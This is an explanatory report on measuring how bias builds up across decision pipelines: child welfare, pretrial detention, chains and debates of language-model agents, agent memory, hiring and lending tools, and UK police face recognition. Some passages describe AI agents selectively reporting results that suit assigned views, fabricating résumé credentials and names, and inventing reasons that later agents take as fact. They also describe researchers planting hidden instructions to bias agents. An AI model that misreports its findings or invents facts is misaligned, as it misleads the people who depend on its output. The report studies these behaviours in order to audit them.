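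That estimate is rough and leaves out the harm to parents who lose their children. The effects of foster care may also differ elsewhere. But the estimate shows why an auditor should find out whether an outcome helps or harms people before recommending how to equalise it, since raising the lower rate and lowering the higher one both close the gap but have very different consequences for the children.

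The screening results are less ambiguous. Among children *without* maltreatment potential, screeners referred Black children for investigation 5.2 percentage points more often than white children. For every 1,000 calls about these Black children, that means 52 more investigations, each lasting up to 30 days, but only about 5 more foster care placements. An auditor who counted only placements would miss most of the families affected.

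### Burdens that the final outcome hides

In their work on pretrial detention, Grossman and colleagues warn that looking only at cumulative disparities can hide harms that people suffer early in the process, as when Manhattan defendants were jailed before prosecutors dropped their cases. They argue that much of the harm of jail comes at the very beginning. A cumulative figure is also little help in deciding what to change, so they recommend measuring disparities both at each decision and across the whole process.

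Their study covered 4,809 cases from a US federal court over ten years. At an initial hearing, a prosecutor can ask the court to hold the defendant until a detention hearing, which usually takes place within three business days. In the meantime, the Pretrial Services Agency investigates the defendant and recommends release or detention. A judge then decides. Grossman and colleagues compared defendants with similar scores on a risk-assessment tool that uses criminal history, age and the type of offence.

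Prosecutors asked for detention 12 percentage points more often for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants of similar risk. The court held 98% of defendants when prosecutors asked for detention and released 92% when they did not. As a result, Hispanic defendants were 13 points less likely to go free at the initial hearing. By the end of the process, the gap in release had narrowed to 6 points, but the defendants who won release later had already spent time in jail.

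Part of the problem was a rule that entitles prosecutors to a detention hearing for certain charges. Hispanic defendants were 15 percentage points more likely than white defendants of similar risk to face such a charge. When the researchers controlled for the entitlement, the gap in prosecutors' requests fell from 12 points to 7. When they controlled for every recorded detail of the case, it fell to 3. An auditor who reported only the 3-point gap would have concluded that prosecutors were nearly neutral and missed a rule that burdened Hispanic defendants and had little connection to their risk.

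At the later stage, Pretrial Services was 5 percentage points less likely to recommend release for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, largely because Black defendants more often had a recorded violation of probation or parole. But judges released the two groups at similar rates after the investigation. Grossman and colleagues suggest that judges could correct the recommendations because they knew more about each defendant by then. At the initial hearing, judges knew little, so they tended to accept what the prosecutor asked for.

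This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving some judges more information than others. The risk scores may also leave out relevant facts that judges and prosecutors know, such as gang membership, and they rely on criminal records that may already reflect biased policing. Still, the results show why bias in recommendations and bias in outcomes should be measured separately. In an AI pipeline, an auditor who found bias in a component's recommendations would have to check whether the next stage follows them.

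The two studies also define equal cases differently. Baron and colleagues compare children by what would actually happen to them at home, which nobody knew when the officials made their decisions. Grossman and colleagues compare defendants by a risk estimate based on information available at the time. If that information is more accurate for one group, a model that ranks everyone correctly on it could pass the Grossman test and fail the Baron test. An auditor should therefore choose a definition before looking at the results.

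### Replacing one stage at a time

Baron and colleagues needed random assignment because they could not rerun a case. An auditor of an AI pipeline can run every case through the original pipeline, replace one stage with a fairer version, and run the cases again. If nothing else has changed, the change in the final disparity is the effect of replacing that stage, including any effect on later stages.

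An experiment by Bohren and colleagues comes close to this. They gave fictitious résumés male or female names and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. The letters for men and women used noticeably different language. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

| Set | Name on the application | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man |
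| C | Female | A woman |

Sets A and B differ only in the name, so comparing them measures direct discrimination by the managers. Sets B and C differ only in the letter, so comparing them measures the effect of the language model's bias. Managers assigned a 21% higher wage to set A than to set C, and rated set A applicants as substantially more likely to be hired. But when the letters were the same, the differences between male and female names were not statistically significant. Bohren and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the disparity came from the letters.

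When more than one stage is biased, the order in which the auditor replaces them matters, as it did in Michigan. Suppose a hiring pipeline has one model that summarises résumés and another that uses the summaries to choose whom to interview. The pipeline interviews 40% of group B, and to keep the example simple, this rate stays the same whichever models are replaced. The invented figures below show what share of equally qualified people in group A it interviews when the auditor replaces one model, both or neither.

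| Summariser | Selector | Group A interviewed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 28% | 12 |
| Replaced | Original | 36% | 4 |
| Original | Replaced | 34% | 6 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 40% | 0 |

If the auditor replaces the summariser first, the gap falls from 12 points to 4, so the summariser seems responsible for 8 points, or 67% of the total. If the auditor replaces the selector first, the gap falls to 6, and replacing the summariser then removes the remaining 6, or 50% of the total. The results differ because the selector amplifies the bias in the summaries. The biased summaries alone cause a gap of 6 points and the biased selector alone causes 4, but together they cause 12. Fixing either model removes the extra 2 points.

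One solution is to average over every possible order, which gives the summariser 7 points and the selector 5. Bohren and colleagues suggest the same kind of average for splitting total discrimination into its direct and systemic parts. This average is known as the Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. To calculate it, the auditor has to test every combination of original and replaced stages, which means 8 tests for three stages and 1,024 for ten. For long pipelines, testing a random sample of orders is more practical.

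The average is useful for dividing responsibility, for example between two vendors, but it does not predict the effect of a particular repair. If the operator can fix only one model this year, the relevant figures are those for replacing each model first, which are 8 points for the summariser and 6 for the selector.

The results also depend on the replacement. A new summariser might have its own bias, or might write such vague summaries that the selector interviews fewer people from both groups. The auditor should therefore report each group's rate as well as the gap, and try more than one replacement where possible. Each run has to start with everyone who entered the pipeline. If the auditor reruns only the cases that passed the original first stage, the test will leave out people whom that stage wrongly rejected and a fairer one might have passed, so it will understate the harm that stage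 did.

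## Measuring accumulation in pipelines of AI agents

In an *agent pipeline*, the stages are AI models that pass their outputs to one another. In experiments, bias has grown from agent to agent in some of these pipelines and shrunk in others.

The results are hard to compare because each team has used its own measure of bias. In nearly all of these systems, every agent sees every case, so there are no pass rates and therefore no stage ratios to multiply. Some of the measures used instead can rise even when no group does worse than another.

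### Preferences that grow more extreme

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, linked four copies of the same language model in a chain and repeated the experiment with eight models. They used 70 scenarios about decisions such as who should receive a kidney transplant or a work visa. Each scenario has three candidates with nearly identical stories but different ages, genders and races. The first agent assigns the candidates probabilities that show its preference and add up to 1, and gives a reason. Each later agent reads the scenario and the reasoning of every earlier agent, then assigns its own probabilities.

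Their main measure is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. It is zero when all the candidates get the same probability and rises as the split becomes more uneven. To calculate it for k candidates, sort the probabilities from smallest to largest, multiply the first by 2 − k − 1, the second by 4 − k − 1 and so on, add up the results and divide by k. With three candidates the multipliers are −2, 0 and 2, so

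Gini coefficient = 2 × (largest probability − smallest probability) ÷ 3

In the paper's example, one agent splits its preference 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.267. The next agent splits it 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.400. (The paper's general formula divides by k − 1, which would give 0.4 and 0.6, but the printed values match division by k.) The *amplification factor* is the later coefficient divided by the earlier one, which is 1.5 here with either divisor.

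The table shows averages over the 70 scenarios.

| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

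Preferences became more extreme in seven of the eight models. The average gap between the most and least preferred candidates grew from 12 to 16 percentage points with GPT-4o and from 40 to 58 with DeepSeek-R1. In five of the seven models, about half or more of the increase came at the first handover. With Gemini-1.5-pro, preferences became more even, so the paper's claim that a simple chain "consistently amplifies" bias is too strong.

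Li and colleagues suggest that the first agent leans slightly towards one candidate by chance and invents a reason, which later agents treat as evidence. Consistent with this explanation, preferences in their chains of DeepSeek models grew more extreme when each agent received the whole history than when it received only the previous agent's opinion.

Bias still grew in the same seven models when the agents had different professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant). It also grew when different models were combined. In a more densely connected network, the amplification factor was 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 for a combination of the two.

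In another version, the agents had different jobs, and the coefficient rose from first agent to last in all eight models. A "reflector", which reviews the earlier analyses, lowered it in six models, but the summariser after it raised it again in every one. The first agent in this chain is a judge whose instructions mention "fair and unbiased judgments", while the summariser's instructions contain nothing similar. Gemini-1.5-pro's first agent scored 0.149 without a job and only 0.082 as a judge, which left later agents more room to raise the score. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change of job rather than the position in the chain, so the chain of identical agents is a better test of accumulation.

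Even in that chain, the Gini coefficient measures how lopsided a choice is, not the disparity between groups. If a chain strongly preferred the oldest candidate in half of the scenarios and the youngest in the other half, its average coefficient would be high, although it would favour neither age group overall. Li and colleagues did check the direction of the preference in one chain, built from DeepSeek-V3, and found that its final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. That check covers only the last agent, so it can't establish that the preference grew from one agent to the next.

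A lopsided choice can also be reasonable. In the kidney scenario, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents gave the youngest a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 because that patient would probably live longest with the transplant. An even split would not obviously be fairer. In another scenario, about suspending a user's account, the agents had to say which of three users to "prioritise". A chain of DeepSeek-R1 agents raised the probability for a 100-year-old woman from 0.5 to 0.7, but it is unclear whether that made her more likely to lose her account or to keep it.

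The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often they would discriminate without that instruction. It is still good evidence that agents reinforce one another's reasoning.

### Debates between different models

Madigan and colleagues compared outcomes for men and women directly. They tested 20 systems, each with three different language models that debated a case until they agreed or had completed five rounds. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The main measure was the difference in a system's accuracy between men and women.

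Three of the income systems show how varied the results were. In the "open discussion" format, agents respond to one another from the start. In the "drafts first" format, each agent writes an answer alone before seeing the others. The figures are gaps in percentage points.

| Members of the system | Each member alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
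| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. The third system's gap matched that of its least biased member in one format and was between those of its members in the other. GPT-4.1 belonged to all three systems, so knowing its bias would not have helped an auditor predict each system's gap.

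Some of this variation may be due to chance. The income test used 488 people, which gives each gap a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Comparisons between a system and its members are more precise because they all judged the same people, but a difference of two points is still weak evidence.

Across all the systems, debate typically narrowed the accuracy gap slightly, with a median change of -3% for income and -8% for credit risk. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% and 45%, respectively, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled.

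Those extremes are easy to misread because each one compares a system with just one of its members. In the "drafts first" format, the third system's gap is 24% worse than Claude's but 37% better than Grok's. A long list of large increases therefore means that debate can be much worse than using one particular member, not that it is often worse than using any of them. With only 20 systems, the worst 1% is also very few comparisons.

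Depending on the measure, an auditor could also describe the same debates as a great success or a slight failure. The median gap between men and women fell by 80% in the share of actual high earners correctly identified, which is the measure closest to equal opportunity. The gap in precision, meaning the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, rose by 6%.

### Agents told to favour one group

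In both of these experiments, the bias came from the models themselves. Wu and colleagues instead added it on purpose, which made it possible to trace. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course, and a hidden instruction told some of the agents to favour women, or men, in borderline cases. The researchers then measured how far the predictions moved:

bias score = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

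Suppose a pipeline predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail. With the hidden instruction, it predicts 20% for women and 35% for men. The score is the drop for women plus the rise for men, or 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Unlike a Gini coefficient, this score shows which group the instruction favors, and it excludes any gap that existed before the instruction.

In the simplest version, one agent makes the predictions. A second version adds an agent that first summarises patterns in the data. The full pipeline also has a conventional statistical model and a judge. If the predicting agent and the statistical model agree on whether a student will fail, the pipeline uses the statistical model's estimate; otherwise, the judge decides.

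The table shows results for a mathematics course, with an instruction to favour women. It compares the joint score, measured when all three agents in the full pipeline had the instruction, with the sum of the separate scores, each measured when only one agent had it.

| Model | Sum of separate scores | All three agents at once | One predicting agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
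| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

The paper concludes that multi-agent systems amplify bias beyond the sum of their agents' biases, but its table clearly supports this only for Gemini 3. GPT-5.4's joint score is also above the sum, though the difference is within the margin of error. The other three models' joint scores are below the sum. On data from a Portuguese-language course, no model clearly exceeded the sum.

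Gemini 3's result probably comes from how the judge works. The instruction has little effect (0.008) when only the judge has it, because the judge sees only the cases on which the predicting agent and the statistical model disagree. When only the predicting agent has it, that agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, but an unbiased judge can overrule it. When all the agents have it, more cases go to the judge, and the judge is biased in the same direction. Testing the agents one at a time would have made the judge look like a much stronger safeguard than it was.

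Whether this counts as amplification depends on the comparison, because Gemini 3's joint score is still slightly lower than the score for one biased agent working alone. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the full pipeline reduced the effect of the instruction by roughly half or more, even when every agent was biased, probably because the statistical model had no such instruction.

In the two-agent version, Gemini 3's separate scores of 0.476 and 0.228 add up to 0.704, well above its joint score of 0.497. GPT-5.4's joint score was 0.132, lower than its 0.165 when only the predicting agent had the instruction. GPT-5.4 was therefore affected too, although the paper describes its scores as near zero in almost all conditions.

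The mathematics test set had only about 79 students, and a hidden instruction to favour women is cruder than the bias a model picks up in training. But if a pipeline uses the same model at every stage, each stage will probably have the same bias, so the joint test is closer to real use than the separate tests.

### Telling a disparity from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question, and this randomness can look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that they had made this mistake in an earlier draft of their work. They had asked models to score job applicants, borrowers and patients whose profiles were identical except for names suggesting one of six combinations of race and gender. For each profile, they subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest and compared this spread with the difference between two runs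 on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity.

The comparison was unfair, because six random numbers usually spread out more than two do. If the names had no effect and the noise followed a normal curve, the spread across six groups would still average about 2.25 times the difference between two runs. Nearly all of the apparent disparity was therefore an artefact. The right baseline is the spread across six runs on the same input.

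With that correction, Morla and colleagues tested four models on 7,909 decisions, under conditions meant to resemble increasingly capable agents. In the simplest condition, the model decided immediately. In others, it reasoned first, simulated a panel discussion, or could ask for more information. Disparities did not rise steadily from one condition to the next. This is weak evidence about pipelines, because each condition was a single call to a model, with no handover between agents.

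They did find small, consistent differences in four of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men got the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. To detect these differences, they randomly swapped the group labels within each set of matched profiles and checked how often this produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones.

The same check would help in studies of accumulation. A Gini coefficient can't be negative, so random unevenness always raises it, and agents that became more erratic along a chain would appear more biased. An auditor should run each case several times and test whether the *same* group loses out at each stage.

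### Bias that builds up in memory

Many agents store past interactions in a long-term memory and search it when a new case arrives, so a pipeline's earlier outputs can feed into its later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how an agent can guess that someone probably has a low income, store the guess and use it in every later interaction. The agent then treats the guess as a fact, although no official record contains it and a request to correct the person's records won't change it.

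Memory can also carry bias from one person's case to another's. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested six models with three memory systems over 100 interactions. The users asked ordinary questions, but in some runs up to 30% included a biased remark, such as blaming a setback at work on a particular group. Every 20 interactions, the researchers asked the agent to score qualities such as likely salary or creditworthiness for people who differed only in a group attribute. The agent could read its memory during these tests but not add to it, so the tests did not affect later results.

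The measure was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three groups averaging 60, 62 and 64 would have a standard deviation of 1.6. The table shows how much this measure rose over 80 interactions for two of the models, at the highest rate of biased remarks.

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +0.72 |
| LangMem | +2.31 | +2.43 |
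| Letta | +1.72 | +0.23 |

Ma and colleagues report that closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely drifted, while large models with publicly available weights drifted. In their table, however, with LangMem, Claude drifted as much as DeepSeek did, so the memory system seems to matter as well as the model. A small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, also drifted little. The researchers suggest this was because it was worse at picking up cues from context.

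When the remarks concerned only one kind of group, bias also increased in 70% of the comparisons involving other kinds. For example, remarks that portrayed poor people as unreliable often led to lower scores for racial minorities. Noise alone would increase bias in about half of the comparisons, so some spillover seems likely, but the 70% figure doesn't measure its size. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases.

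A bias can also outlast its source within a single discussion. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of agents assessed job candidates over several rounds, and one agent's prompt made it biased by ethnicity. The bias quickly spread to the whole panel and remained after the researchers removed the prompt.

Both results create a problem for auditors who replace one stage at a time. If they swap out a biased agent but leave the memory or the conversation in place, the disparity may persist, and they could wrongly conclude that the agent did not cause it. To find the cause, they need to restart the pipeline from a clean state. To find out how the pipeline treats people today, they should test a copy with its current memory, since a freshly installed version may behave quite differently.

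### Hiring and lending

These experiments do not yet closely resemble the systems that companies use. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes screening software with separate modules for classifying, summarising, scoring and deciding, much like the pipelines in earlier examples. Research on such systems is mostly about problems other than group disparities.

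One of these problems is invented information. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes how a model that rewrites a résumé may add a certification the applicant doesn't have, and the next model may then write interview questions that assume it is real. The test résumés had no names, to protect privacy, but the fully automated pipeline made some up. Removing names at entry therefore doesn't guarantee that later stages won't see one, and a name can suggest race or gender.

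Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested a pipeline that does drop cases. They created 600 pairs of résumés and job adverts, a third of them strong matches, a third borderline and a third weak. A simple rule first rejected 203 pairs, nine of them borderline, because the résumé named fewer than 10% of the required skills. For the rest, an agent given only the résumé answered questions from an agent given only the job advert, until the exchange led to a pass or a rejection. They compared the pipeline with a single model call given both documents.

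With GPT-5.5, the two-agent pipeline passed 39.3% of all applications and the single call passed 33.3%. Gao and Jiang also loosened the single call's cut-off so that both methods passed the same number of borderline applications. Over three runs, the single call passed 43 of these applications every time and the two-agent pipeline passed 36 every time, but only 24 were on both lists. A company could therefore switch methods, see no change in its overall pass rate, and not notice that different people were getting through.

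We don't know whether the switch would favour any group, because the résumés used placeholder names and the experiment was not designed to compare groups. The experiment does show why one run is not enough. Gao and Jiang later reran the two-agent pipeline on applications that it had passed three times out of three, using both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 36 applications that the single call had also passed every time, 34 again passed all three new runs, compared with only 11 of the other 20.

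*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested models on real mortgage applications that did not state the applicant's race. Some models made noticeably different decisions for applications from areas with large minority populations. Mistral's decisions showed almost no difference, but it gave applicants from those areas different and more numerous reasons for denial. Each model worked alone, so bias could not accumulate across stages. In a chain, however, a later stage might receive those reasons, and an auditor who had checked only the decisions would miss the disparity in them. Disparities can also pass between stages without written reasons, as in the medical system studied in *Disparity Laundering* (2026), where agents passed them on through urgency levels and test orders.

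### When accumulation appears

The experiments suggest that bias is most likely to grow when later agents rely on earlier agents' reasoning and have no other information. The identical agents in Li and colleagues' chains had only the scenario and one another's opinions. Growth is less likely when part of the system draws on a separate source, like the statistical model that Wu and colleagues added. Using different models protects less reliably, since it usually helped a little in debates but did not stop preferences from growing more extreme in the mixed network. Because the experiments used different tasks and measures, these patterns are better treated as hypotheses to test on a particular pipeline than as rules.

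An early test can miss bias that appears later. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI research agents opposing views on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare, and had them analyse data over ten rounds. Their results were nearly identical after the first round but diverged later, partly because the agents tried different analyses and partly because they chose to report results that suited their assigned views. The study tested biased opinions rather than bias against groups of people, but a hiring agent's treatment of different groups could diverge in the same way if it searches for evidence and then selects what to pass on.

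The largest gap in the evidence concerns filters, the stages that remove cases before the next stage. Of these systems, only Gao and Jiang's pipeline clearly has one, and it has no data on groups. None of the experiments has therefore measured the ratios between groups at each stage and checked how they combine into an end-to-end ratio. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by giving matched résumés names that suggest different groups, running them several times through a search, a shortlist and a final selection, and recording who remained after each stage. They could then test each stage separately on the full set of résumés and compare the product of those ratios with the actual end-to-end ratio.

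## Face search from detection to recommendation

British police use two systems that resemble the invented footage system in the first section. In *live* face recognition, software compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. In *retrospective* search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and software looks for similar faces in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos.

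In live recognition, a wrong match harms the passer-by, whom officers may stop. In a retrospective search, it harms someone whose photo is in the database, who may become a suspect in someone else's crime.

The most detailed measurements come from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. It tested several products on a dataset collected in 2022 for a study of one of them (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The dataset has pictures and street video of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It also has about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

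### Cameras and detection

To measure the first stage, an auditor would need to know who walks past each camera, which police totals don't show. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, London's Metropolitan Police announced that a pilot in Croydon had scanned almost half a million faces with one false alert, but did not release the full evaluation. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and also produced one false match. These totals suggest that false alerts are rare, but one in each trial can't show whether they fall more often on one group.

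The software then has to detect a face. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard pedestrian-detection software was less accurate on driving footage for people with darker skin. The disparity at this stage seems to be small in good conditions. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a newer product on footage of the volunteers walking past street cameras. At a lenient setting, it recognised white volunteers on 94.2% of walks and Black volunteers on 97.4%.

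Software can't recognise a face it hasn't detected, so it must have detected at least as many faces as it recognised. The ratio of Black to white detection rates therefore lies between 0.97 and 1.06. But more of the Black volunteers came on the day with the best results, and all the filming took place on sunny days, so the ratio could be quite different on a dark street.

### Wrong matches in the police database

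Matching software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The operator sets a *threshold*, and the software returns only faces that score above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. According to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026), newer software has not removed these differences in tests of whether two photos show the same person.

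The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second set was false.

| Threshold | False matches, white | False matches, Black | Ratio, Black to white | Correct matches, white | Correct matches, Black |
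|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 4.4 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 9.9 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | About 140 | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | Undefined | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Undefined | 91.3% | 86.9% |

These disparities are far larger than the 10% tilts in earlier examples. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio grows about thirtyfold while the gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5. The 140 figure is very uncertain because the white rate probably comes from a single false match. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software misses 13% of the Black people and 9% of the white people who are in the database.

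The average for Black volunteers also combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

Since false matches usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, the harm also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated which groups the top wrong candidates would belong to at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally often for each group, 37% of these candidates would be Black women and 4% white men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, the figures would be 9% and 29%. The software is the same in both cases, so an auditor who tests only the software can't tell which group will be wrongly matched most often.

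A better algorithm can reduce disparity more than a better threshold can. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the planned replacement made no errors on the same pictures, and so showed no disparity, at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. When the laboratory set the threshold far too low, at 2010, the false-match rate was 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

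Real searches are harder than this test. The police database is about 100 times larger, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. The test pictures were also mostly clear, and blurred pictures may lower the scores of true matches until no threshold separates them from false matches.

### Wrong alerts on the street

The next table uses the laboratory's results for live recognition. The laboratory tested a watchlist of 180,000 faces, much larger than those police use, and estimated that a watchlist of 18,000 would produce a tenth as many false alerts. The table applies that reduction to each group.

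| Threshold | False alerts per 100,000 walks, white | False alerts per 100,000 walks, Black | Correct alerts, white | Correct alerts, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 698 | 94% | 97% |
| 45 | 12 | 352 | 92% | 96% |
| 50 | 0 | 171 | 90% | 93% |
| 55 | 0 | 54 | 88% | 91% |
| 60 | 0 | 18 | 85% | 88% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 81% | 84% |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. The laboratory considers the system equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because there were only seven false alerts at 55, too few for a test to have much chance of finding a significant difference. The alerts involved three people, and the published averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. At thresholds of 50 and below, where there were more errors, the differences were significant.

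The laboratory's verdict also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 faces on the list, a Black woman walking past the camera would cause a false alert about 1 time in 375. Police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory calls this setting inequitable. With 1,800 faces, the rate would be about 1 in 3,750 and the same threshold counts as equitable, although the ratio between groups has not changed. An absolute limit is a sensible test of whether errors are common enough to matter, but it doesn't measure whether they fall equally across groups.

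Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### What officers see and do

In a live system, officers see one suggested match and can compare it with the person in front of them. In a retrospective search, they may receive a list of candidates. Without a threshold, the software always returns a list, so if the suspect isn't in the database, a reviewer has to reject every face on it.

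People are not very good at checking face search results. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a match in candidate lists from a passport system. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The experiment measured accuracy, not how readily police act on a suggestion, but it gives reason to doubt that a human check will remove most false matches.

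Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which the police inspectorate for England and Wales found some officers relying too much on matches. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a few cases, relying heavily on the results led to inappropriate action. Inspectors also found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

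Officers' preferences can affect the earlier stages too. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database search in September 2024 and raised the search's threshold. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

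In the laboratory's test, by comparison, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced correct matches only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The much larger drop in practice has two likely explanations. Many of the lost leads may have been false matches, or the pictures police submit may be so poor that true matches also get low scores. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, and the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold.

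The available counts give little information about how often officers act on a wrong suggestion. In the Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2024–25, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct and there were 962 arrests, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. Few alerts were false, but the totals don't show what happened to the ten people wrongly matched. In Scotland, police recorded 81 positive matches from 4,006 retrospective searches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

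Arrests are also too narrow a measure of harm. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from national database searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Live cameras in London wrongly identified one man, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### A combined estimate

The estimate below is of how much more likely an innocent Black person is than an innocent white person to be stopped because of a false alert from a live system. The stage ratios can be multiplied only if each describes people who reached that stage. No public dataset follows the same people from camera to stop, so the estimate combines one measured stage with two assumptions.

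| Stage | Ratio, Black to white | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past a camera | 1 to 2 | Assumption |
| Trigger a false alert | 2.7 to 23 | Laboratory test at threshold 40, with and without an adjustment to the watchlist |
| Be stopped after a false alert | 0.8 to 1.25 | Assumption |
| All stages | About 2 to 58 | Product |

The table has no separate row for detection because the laboratory divided the number of false alerts by the total number of volunteers' walks, including those on which the software detected no face. The false-alert rate already includes any disparity in detection, so multiplying by a detection ratio would count that disparity twice.

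The upper figure for false alerts is the measured one, 698 divided by 30. The lower figure allows for the make-up of the watchlist. NIST (2022) gives a formula for this. For a person in group i, when false matches are rare,

false-alert rate = sum over groups j of (chance of falsely matching one face in group j × number of faces in group j)

The test had equal numbers of Black and white faces. But the arrest figures the laboratory cites for England and Wales include 8.6 arrests of white people for every arrest of a Black person. Suppose a watchlist had the same proportions, and people only matched faces from their own group. White passers-by would then have 8.6 times as many potential lookalikes on the list as Black passers-by, so the ratio would fall from 23 to about 2.7 (23 ÷ 8.6). Some false matches are between people from different groups, so the true ratio for such a watchlist would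 probably be higher.

Under the assumption about cameras, police could place them where Black people walk past up to twice as often. Under the assumption about officers, they could act on false alerts up to a fifth less often for either group. If officers were better at rejecting false matches for one group than for the other, they could also cancel much of the disparity or add to it.

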